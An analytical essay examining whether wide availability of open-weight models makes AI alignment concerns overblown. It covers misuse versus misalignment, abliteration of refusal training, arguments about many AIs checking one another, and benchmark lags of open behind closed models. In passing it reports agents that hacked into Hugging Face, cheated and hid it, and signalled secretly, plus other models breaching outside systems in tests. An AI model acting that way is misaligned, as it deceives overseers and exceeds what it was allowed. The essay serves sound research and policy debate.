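# Whether AI alignment concerns are overblown because model weights will become widely available and local training becomes cheap

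## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI model to pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model acts against those intentions without anyone asking it to, and researchers worry that a very capable one could do irreversible harm. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access. Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it, and the developer cannot supervise what they do with it.

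One argument runs from there to the conclusion that worry about alignment is misplaced. At its strongest it goes like this. A model is a file, and people copy files. Some developers give theirs away, others will lose theirs to a thief or a disgruntled employee, and whatever one laboratory can train, its rivals learn to train a little later. Meanwhile chips get cheaper and methods improve, until running such a model, and eventually making one, comes within ordinary reach. At that point no company can filter what the model answers, see who is using it or switch it off. Careful work at a few laboratories then settles how those laboratories' own copies behave, while everyone else has a capable model too and can use it for protection as well as for mischief. The argument has four steps:

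1. The weights of capable models will become widely available.
2. Running and training such models will become cheap.
3. Safeguards that need a developer to control access will therefore stop working.
4. So concern about alignment is overblown.

Steps 1 to 3 are forecasts, and prices, test scores and release decisions are evidence for or against them. They can also come true partly. For example, a company may still guard its newest model while last year's equivalent is on a million laptops. Step 4 is an inference that facts about chip prices can't establish without another premise. That premise may be that misaligned models do less harm when everybody has a model, which is an empirical claim and the most interesting version of the argument. It could instead be that nobody should worry about what nobody can control, but this is poor reasoning, since an asteroid we couldn't deflect would still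 be worth worrying about. Or "alignment" may just mean the protections that companies put around their models, in which case step 4 follows almost directly from step 3. That last reading rests on a confusion, and explaining it requires looking at what a model is.

### Weights, and how they spread

A taxi firm could predict fares from distances using a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, in the formula fare = *a* + *b* × kilometres. The firm trains the model by starting with arbitrary weights, comparing the formula's predictions with thousands of old receipts, and adjusting both weights after each error until the errors stop shrinking. Using the trained weights to get an answer is called inference. If the weights settle at *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the predicted fare for a 10-kilometre trip is 3 + 2 × 10 = 23. A firm in another city that obtains these weights can fine-tune them instead of starting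 over, which means continuing the training on a few dozen of its own receipts. It might finish with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2.

A language model has billions of weights and is trained on text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining, the stage that builds a model from scratch, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, and generating a single answer takes even less. Step 2 therefore contains more than one prediction, since running and fine-tuning a model could become trivial for a household while pretraining a frontier model stays beyond almost everyone.

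Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places open-weight models between closed models and fully open-source ones, because their developers publish the weights but not the methods used to produce them. Anyone with the weights has the whole model, even without the data it was trained on.

Developers can spread weights deliberately by releasing them. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued against licensing AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), distinguishes release, which means handing weights and code to a third party, from deployment, which means putting a model to use inside the company or through a service. A company can deploy a model to millions of customers without releasing its weights or code.

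Weights can also leak when someone with legitimate access passes them on. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, points out that even a closed frontier model is only a few terabytes of data, so one insider with the wrong goals could leak it. Outsiders can also steal weights, and Howard's list of methods includes blackmail and bribery. Antirez notes that developers release an open model after testing it and after similarly capable models have been on sale for some time. But a leak can put an untested model into circulation the day it exists, and no rule about what developers may publish will prevent that.

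Finally, another group can train a comparable model itself, without obtaining the original's weights. In 2023 Howard estimated that this would cost around $100 million, and he thought hundreds of companies could still afford it if the cost rose past a billion. He also imagined volunteers pooling their gaming computers. A shortcut is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival of the taxi firm could collect 200 quotes from its website and fit an *a* and a *b* to them without seeing the originals. As Bengio and colleagues observe, distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it can spread a closed model's abilities to people who never had its weights.

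### Alignment and the safeguards around a model

Suppose the taxi firm's website refuses to quote trips to a certain address, logs who asks, and bans customers who ask too often. Someone who copies the 3 and the 2 copies none of these protections. Centralised safeguards are similar. They include monitoring, filters, account bans and the power to withdraw a model, and they all require users to reach the model through the developer. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since a system wraps models in an interface and may add a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

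In one 2026 case, Anthropic found people using its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone".

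Alignment, by contrast, is a property of the model. A model's weights largely determine what it tends to pursue, and they are the same on a laptop as in a data centre. A local copy is therefore as aligned or misaligned as the original until someone changes it, but nobody is monitoring it. Step 3 could be true whether or not models are aligned, but it would remove one safeguard if they are not.

Developers fine-tune most models to refuse dangerous requests. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file can remove them with further training. Hobbyists call one way of removing refusals "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many writers call refusal training "alignment", and if that is all the word means, open weights do let any user delete alignment. Other people use the word in nearly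 the opposite sense. Personal notes by dmarx define an aligned model as one that obeys its controller's intentions and describe guardrails as an obstacle to that. By this definition, an abliterated model may be better aligned with the person running it.

Both usages concern misuse, in which a person deliberately gets a model to do harm, rather than misalignment, in which a model does harm that no person asked for. Most of the public argument over open weights is about misuse, and much confusion comes from applying its conclusions to misalignment without noticing the difference.

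### Who holds which part

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a literature review by a Drexel University engineer who also has a law practice, makes the fullest case for the forecasts. Sokhansanj argues that laws and technical safeguards rest on an unstated assumption that AI runs in data centres that somebody can find. Even an open model in a rented data centre leaves a physical trace and involves an owner with money at stake, whereas a model on a laptop does neither and may not even need an internet connection. He judged in mid-2025 that models small enough to run on a laptop were only months behind the best proprietary ones. His claim about cost is more cautious than step 2. He allows that training a frontier model may still take a massive data centre, but argues that developers can then use its outputs to train small models that run at home.

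Sokhansanj also ran a small test, sending the same kinds of harmful request to hosted chatbots and to open models running on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. When he asked for election disinformation, the hosted chatbots refused, except that the one from the French company Mistral complied for American elections but not for French ones. The local models generally complied. When he asked about violent revolution, the local models mostly refused as well. The clear exception was an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which gave instructions for attacks on buildings. He does not present the test as rigorous, and it mostly compares different models, so it cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of where it runs. Still, the local refusals show that Cappos's "gone" is too strong for protections inside the weights, which remain until someone removes them.

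Sokhansanj accepts most of steps 1 to 3 but concludes that society needs new safeguards. He wants ways to trace AI-generated content, safe computing environments that users can configure, oversight spread across open-source communities, and legal protection for people who act responsibly. An earlier preprint of the paper, *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), is more dramatic and describes regulatory frameworks that "collapse", whereas the published version describes them as unable to reach decentralised systems. He worries throughout about misuse in disinformation, hacking and biology, and says little about models that misbehave on their own. He admits that there is little direct evidence of misuse with local models.

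In a post published in July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists "serious alignment problems" among his concerns about powerful models. He thinks open weights may raise the risk, because guardrails are hard to apply to them, monitoring is difficult and nobody can recall them. Step 3 relies on these same facts, which he takes as grounds for more concern. He asks for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, and critics accused it of wanting a ban on open ones to protect its business. Amodei denies that and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

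Amodei was answering an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter followed the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and talk in the Trump administration of acting against open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by August 2. The signatories want step 1 to happen, and they concede the core of step 3, that once released, weights are "beyond the original developer's control". But they also call the risks "real and distinct" and argue that outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults and build better safeguards, which would matter little to people who thought safety concerns were overblown.

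Defenders of open models do not all accept step 1 in its strong form either. *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, a second-hand summary of the researcher Nathan Lambert's views, says he expects open models to fall further behind closed ones in overall ability. antirez ranks open weights as the mildest of AI's risks, but he thinks an event leading to human extinction is possible. He sees that danger in leaks and in accidents inside the laboratories.

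Howard seems to come closest to holding the whole chain. He calls the attempt to control the use of AI "pointless and ineffective", since people will copy, steal or retrain whatever companies lock away, and he argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model harmless any more than a computer or a pen. These claims cover steps 1 and 3, but he only partly supports step 2, because he sees models of a given size getting cheaper to train while the best models keep growing. However, he concludes that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. He also explicitly assumes that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and says there is little to discuss if progress stalls, so his argument can't depend on the danger being small.

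Howard's essay is partly sceptical about advanced AI itself. He quotes Aidan Gomez, one of the inventors of the architecture behind today's language models, who called debating extinction by a superintelligence "an absurd use of our time", and he cites an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 is below 1%. Neither point depends on who holds the weights. Howard also argues that developing a model is harmless because it cannot do harm until somebody uses it. That premise does bear on alignment, and antirez disagrees with it. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory while a new model is being tested, and cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Howard could reply that testing an agent with access to tools already counts as use, but then rules that apply only to "use" would also have to cover testing inside the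 laboratory, which is much of what he set out to resist.

Other sceptics reach something like step 4 without steps 1 to 3. Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, complains that talk of existential risk confuses speculative future danger with harm happening now. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* includes researchers who are optimistic for a different reason, which is that models absorb human values from the text they learn from. Neither point depends on weights leaving a company's servers. A forum post, *What am I missing re open source LLMs*, is closer to the argument at issue. Its author doubts that open models will be catastrophic, partly because most people who have them will use them for good, including for defence, but allows that some forms of AI might not work that way.

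None of these writers asserts all four steps, so the complete claim is best treated as a composite of their views. The closest to a full statement is *Unaligned AI is coming regardless*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Its author imagines superintelligence so simple that someone puts the code online and people run it on a graphing calculator to show off. The author thinks an unaligned AI is close to certain in that world, but that there would be a great many AIs, and that "adding a few unaligned AIs to a world of unaligned people" is probably one of the less dangerous outcomes. The author calls working on alignment "great" but says "it is not the future we should be prepping for". The post includes wide availability, low cost, loss of control and a reason to be less afraid, but it doesn't call the worry overblown. When a commenter asked what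 would happen if such an AI decided to take the biosphere apart for resources, the author replied that this was also possible and that unaligned did not mean safe.

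## Would wide availability make misaligned AI less dangerous?

Suppose steps 1 to 3 come true, so that everyone has a capable model and no company can watch or stop what people do with it. People have offered several reasons to think alignment worries would then be overblown. Some say there is no point worrying about what nobody can control. Others think the real danger lies in what people do with AI, and that talk of misaligned models distracts from it. Others expect many AIs in many hands to keep one another in check, which is the only one of these reasons that would, if correct, make a misaligned model less dangerous.

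### If nobody can switch it off

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, gives a recent version of the futility argument's premise. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, says a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, because that power comes from the contract under which it sells its service. Two million open models are already on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the laboratories publishing the most capable ones are mostly outside the US government's reach.

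He overstates his case by adding that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026) lists recent disclosures by Anthropic that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships and that China used it to surveil the Uyghur minority. Both were using a closed service, so Anthropic could cut them off. But cutting them off achieves less as open alternatives improve, so Krikorian's main point still holds.

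Losing a company's monitoring of a misaligned model is a reason to worry more about the model. Suppose it would cause 100 units of expected harm without monitoring, and monitoring would prevent 60 of them. Losing the monitoring then raises the expected harm from 40 units to 100. Krikorian doesn't claim otherwise, since he supports open models partly because he thinks openness helps safety. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a July 2026 Hindustan Times editorial, also supports open models and still calls the risks real, though it treats them as challenges to work out.

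A more careful version of the futility argument is that people have limited time and political goodwill, and shouldn't waste either on a lost cause. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, makes this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and doubts that open weights can last, but he wouldn't campaign against them now. He reasons that the coalition behind them is strong, and that governments which ignore a looming threat tend to react hard once it has hurt somebody. In his view, billions of dollars in damage would bring restrictions that campaigners can't win today.

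Alexander makes an exception for a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster to react to, and learning how to align it could take years. This reasoning is close to the reverse of step 4, because it implies that people can wait for a warning before acting on the misuse of open models but need to work on alignment before any warning comes.

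If governments do wait, they need some other protection. In *AI #179 Part 2*, a July 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government thinks of it, and deal with catastrophic risks. The training a model gets before its weights are released is one of the few protections compatible with free publication. Alexander points out that users can undo that training. But people who remove a model's refusals usually want it to obey them, and few people would want a model that deceives its own user. Training a model not to deceive its user therefore probably has a better chance of lasting than training it to refuse requests, although careless retraining could still damage it.

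### Many AIs in many hands

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they planned to give its work away, and they argued that many AIs would balance one another. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander's reply, quotes their interview with Steven Levy. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Levy asked whether this wouldn't empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that humanity keeps its villains in check because most humans are good, and that he likewise expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". His argument covers misalignment as well as misuse, because he feared that a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else could go wrong or fall into an evil person's hands, with nothing to counteract it.

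Alexander objected that Altman was assuming people could use such an AI. He wrote that if Dr. Evil really controlled the first superintelligence, that would be cause for celebration, because any human control over it was more than anyone had a right to expect. He proposed thinking about two developers instead. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident in it, while Dr. Amoral skips testing to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander thought openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world determine how quickly AI is deployed.

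The objection is strongest if AI improves in a sudden jump. Alexander imagined a system that is as clever as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by February 1. No balance would have time to form, because nobody would have the AIs for long enough to set them against each other. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, because there would be many roughly equal AIs and time to adjust them until they cooperated.

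Alexander has since changed his mind about part of this. He says that in 2016 he and others assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could be their own frontier laboratory. They didn't yet know how much computing power would matter. Today someone who downloads a model's weights can use it but can't readily improve on it, and he describes himself as neutral about open weights. He also says the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If closed models are aligned and an open one turns out to be dangerous, people would have about six months to prepare, with the stronger AIs to help them.

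This is also a balance argument, but Altman wanted no AI to be far ahead of the rest, while Alexander's reassurance depends on the guardians being ahead. They would lose that lead if steps 1 and 2 came true in full. The reassurance also depends on the guardians being aligned, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align them.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines the balance argument in more detail. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, used "openness" to mean publishing code and research rather than weights, but much of what he wrote applies to both. He separates the control problem, roughly his term for alignment, from the political problem of getting whoever holds the AI to use it for the common good. Openness may help with the political problem by making it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits.

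Bostrom expects wide availability to make the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose that a finished system needs another six months of safety work. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a week behind would lose the lead to somebody less careful. Close competition would also discourage developers from using a safety method that works but makes the AI run a hundred times slower. With enough competitors, Bostrom expects at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

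He then considers whether a large number of AIs would restrain any that went wrong. He notes that modern humans once shared the planet with other hominid species, and that competition among individual humans did little to help those species survive. People could also be harmed without any AI intending it. Simple trading programs helped cause the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, although nobody had designed the programs to do that together. More capable systems could interact in ways that are harder to foresee, even if each does what its owner asked.

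Bostrom describes a world in which openness would make AI safer. The AIs would have different goals, none could seize control alone or in a coalition, and they would compete to serve people much as companies compete for customers. He doubts that this would last without a state powerful enough to police them. He also offers a less attractive comparison to seventeenth-century Europe, in which the AIs are like the strong states and human populations are like small principalities hoping to find safety by siding with the winning coalition.

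### What a balance would need

AIs could reliably check one another only if they had comparable power, their defences kept pace with attacks, and they didn't all fail in the same ways. None of these conditions follows from steps 1 to 3.

Having the same weights doesn't give people the same power. If everyone has the same file, a household might run one copy while a company or government runs a million. Bostrom similarly says that access to computing power matters relatively more once everybody has the same algorithms. A misaligned AI that got control of a data centre could face many guardian AIs, each running on a laptop, that would have to coordinate to match it.

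Equal power wouldn't be enough if guardians could only threaten to retaliate. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's post from September 2026, doubts that theories of nuclear deterrence can be carried over to AI. Deterrence works much less well on terrorist groups than on states. It also requires the capacity to hurt the other side, and it is unclear what would hurt an AI. Guardians might therefore have to stop attacks, which is harder than discouraging them.

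Whether guardian models could stop a misaligned AI depends on whether it must get past all of them or only one. Suppose ten guardians each fail 10% of the time, independently. If any one of them can stop an attack on everybody's behalf, the attack succeeds only when all ten fail, and the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if each guards a different building, and a breach of any one building is a disaster for everyone, the attacker needs only one guardian to fail. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

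Wide availability sometimes helps defenders in computer security. A programmer with a capable model can find a flaw before an attacker does, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. In biology, it may help attackers more. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. He expects that if many independent groups can make it, someone will eventually release it, perhaps by accident.

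The number of people involved also matters. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a LessWrong post, that the common reassurance that the world has lived with nuclear weapons for decades may be fair for nation states but not for millions or billions of individuals. A simple calculation supports him. If each of a million people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to a million separately run models that very occasionally misbehave.

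The one-in-ten-billion figure also depends on the failures being independent. If the ten guardians are copies of one model, with an inherited flaw that shows up in 10% of attacks, all ten fail together 10% of the time. That is a billion times as often as if their failures were independent, and adding another ninety copies wouldn't help. Even a partly shared flaw removes most of the protection. If a common weakness defeats all ten guardians in 1% of attacks, and the rest of each one's 10% failure rate is independent, all ten fail about 1% of the time, which is a hundred million times as often as with full independence.

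Real models are somewhere between identical and independent, and nobody seems to know where. Bostrom thought openness would bring more developers but also more similar designs, so he called its effect on diversity ambiguous. Releasing weights probably makes models more similar than publishing research does, because everybody who downloads the weights starts with the same model. The capable open models also come from fairly few developers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most are Chinese and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Distillation could make models even more alike by passing on a model's flaws along with its skills.

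Separately trained models may go wrong in the same way too. In *AI #178* (2026), Mowshowitz blames OpenAI's Hugging Face incident on training methods that he says produce similar misalignment across the industry. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside systems without authorisation during tests. These cases are a reason to doubt that separate companies' models would fail independently, but they are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere, since a mistake in the test setup gave Meta's model its internet access.

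The balance argument does support the limited conclusion that one misaligned model would probably do less harm among many aligned models than with no rivals, if the aligned models had enough computing power and no common flaw. But a model that ignores an attack or joins it protects nobody, so most of the defending models would have to be aligned, preferably by different methods. An argument that relies on so much successful alignment work can't show that concern about alignment is overblown.

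### Misuse as the real danger

The displacement argument is that people should be worrying about something other than misaligned models, not that those models have become less dangerous. In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published a forceful version by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI. They expect AI to bring real risks, including catastrophic ones, but mainly because governments, criminals and others will use it as a tool. They call the concept of misalignment "incoherent" because people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website for an answer against instructions. They also argue that humans have no single will for a model to be aligned with.

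They also claim that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. They say every high-profile incident happened in a setting that developers had designed to test a model's limits. They compare these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out when it will fail.

The complaint about the word applies to a lot of writing on AI, but separating misuse from misalignment answers most of it. A model that makes a bioweapon on request is being misused, while a model that breaks into a website against the wishes of its developer, its user and the website's owner is misaligned. Human disagreement is a harder problem, because an army and a hospital may want very different things from a well-aligned model, but it matters less in the website case, where all three parties object.

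The essay also explains well how misalignment can arise. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, training rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it, then used these tactics in new situations. They also communicated secretly through message boards, which is quite different from AIs checking one another. Neither this behavior nor concern about misalignment requires a conscious machine with desires of its own.

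The record of released models is reassuring about today's supervised products, but it is much weaker evidence about the world predicted in steps 1 to 3. According to the essay, OpenAI had intentionally disabled the safeguards it uses in its commercial products before the Hugging Face incident. Someone running open weights at home doesn't have those safeguards either. If supervised models behave well and unsupervised ones sometimes don't, the record gives little reason to worry less about a future without supervision.

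Other writers want to redirect attention without dismissing misalignment. GZERO Media expects bad actors to misuse AI, but also accepts that a model could go rogue and cause mischief on a smaller scale than extinction. It wants regulation for both. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its two writers reposted with a new preface in October 2026, argues that estimates of the chance of extinction don't come from any validated method. The preface adds that putting extinction and superintelligence at the centre is counterproductive to a broader conception of safety. The unreliability of the estimates is a good reason for a government not to set priorities by somebody's guess of 10%. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so this doesn't show that the danger is small.

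A growing risk from misuse can lead a government to give misalignment lower priority without making misalignment any less likely. Suppose the risk from misuse grows from 1 unit to 9 while the risk from misalignment grows from 1 to 2. Misalignment's share of the total would fall from half to less than a fifth, even though the risk from it had doubled. The two risks could easily grow together, since more capable models, more copies and less supervision would contribute to both.

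Misuse and misalignment could end in the same disaster. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026), he writes that it may be secondary whether a nihilistic individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI releases them. Tighter security at biological laboratories would help against all three. Other measures would help against only some of them. Banning a terrorist's account does nothing about a misaligned model, and a model that faithfully does what its user wants could be very helpful to a terrorist. Concern about misuse is therefore a reason to add precautions to alignment work rather than replace it.

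### Before release and after it

There are two other objections to step 4, and their reasons are nearly opposite. One is that wide availability is mostly irrelevant, because the worst misalignment would arise at the frontier before anyone released the weights. The other is that availability makes alignment more urgent, because nobody can recall released copies.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, makes the case about the frontier. The author discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models. The danger, in this LessWrong post of 24 November, is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build more capable AIs until one is too powerful to contain. Current open models aren't intelligent enough to do this and can't work for long enough at a stretch, and laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to do it with them. Meanwhile the models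 inside the leading companies are far ahead, and the gap is "probably widening". danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and says that this doesn't require a ban on open weights.

This conclusion is convenient for somebody in that business, but whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. If it is right, it also weakens the hope that widely available AI would keep misaligned AI in check, because the AI that needs checking is inside a laboratory and nobody outside has anything as capable. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this, since the models involved were still being tested.

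The evidence for a widening gap is less solid. danielms links to a November study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post from the same month by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, summarises the study and the objections to it. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted so much that the public report lacked rigour, and that the company's fast-growing spending on computing power seemed to be driving the gains. The finding also compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show whether developers of open models sped up by less, as they would have to for the gap to widen.

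danielms points to a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as a way to stop the frontier. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and it would ban superintelligent systems permanently. It might not leave open models alone, though. A summary of the bill counts as superintelligent any system that people can easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A sufficiently capable open model could meet that definition even if its developer had tried to limit it.

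The case for urgency is that if people are going to use open models anyway, somebody should be working to make them safe. The think tank CFG, in *can open weight models ever be safe*, notes that copies spread quickly after release and that developers decide whether to release a model on their own judgment, without shared standards. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly to avoid ceding the field to China.

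Mcmurchie argues that later progress may not help, because better safety methods will protect new models but can't fix old ones. He expects that by 2035 anyone will find it trivial to get past the protections on a model from 2026, while some of what the model can do, especially in biology, will be just as deadly as it is now. He admits that his examples of possible damage are reckless guesses, and he is writing mainly about misuse, but the difficulty of fixing old models also applies to misalignment. Alexander wrote in 2015 that when Google Maps sends drivers off a cliff, Google quietly patches the program. A developer who discovers after release that an open model deceives its users can publish a corrected version, but the copies already on people's computers will keep the flaw.

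However, misaligned models may become less dangerous over time, unlike dangerous knowledge such as a recipe for a pathogen, which would work as well in 2035 as in 2026. By 2035, a misaligned model from 2026 would face much more capable AIs, and if those were aligned, it might be little more than a nuisance. The permanence of a release is therefore most worrying if the newer models have the same flaw, or if the old one can do its damage before they arrive.

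Much of the disagreement between the two replies is about how closely open models follow the frontier, and whether the people who download them can build anything better. If open models are far behind and can't catch up, most alignment work belongs inside the leading laboratories, and Hedlin's programme is less pressing. If they follow within months, a flaw that goes unnoticed at the frontier could soon be in models on millions of private machines. Testing before release would then be a developer's last chance to fix the flaw in every copy.

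## How far open models trail closed ones in tests

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They run both kinds on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and turn the results into a score for each model. An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well.

The newest calculation, dated December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models over time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Nobody had published a better open model by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models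 with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These lags are all measured on release day, when a model's lag is smallest, so they understate the average lag over time. If developers released a new leading open model every 90 days, and each started 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 days to 154 before each new release and average 109.

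### Tests across many subjects

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models trail closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It averages the lag over every day of a period. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open model was behind by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023.

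That extra month is smaller than the effect of how Epoch defines catching up. Scores on the index are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had used a stricter rule and required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag for 2026 would have been six months.

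The lag is also hard to measure when no closed model has the same score as the open one. In Epoch's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has 151.6 points. That puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, with 153.5. Matching Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while matching it with Gemini 3 Pro gives five.

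CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, published a longer estimate in May 2026. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, about eight months behind the frontier. The centre borrowed its method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

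1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

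DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about twelve. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it nearly six times in ten. But a single ability score describes a model well only if the model is about equally good at everything, and DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
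|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

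DeepSeek V4 Pro had no lag on the mathematics test, but it solved less than half as many hacking challenges as GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's figure for the hacking challenges is an estimate from part of the test.

Open models don't always lag furthest in the same subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

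### Tests of hacking

The lag in hacking ability is worth measuring separately because it is how long defenders can use a closed model to fix software before attackers get an equally capable open one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to measure that time in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. A data analyst might manage the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest call for more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

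The other kind was an attack on a simulated company network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions likely to set off an alarm.

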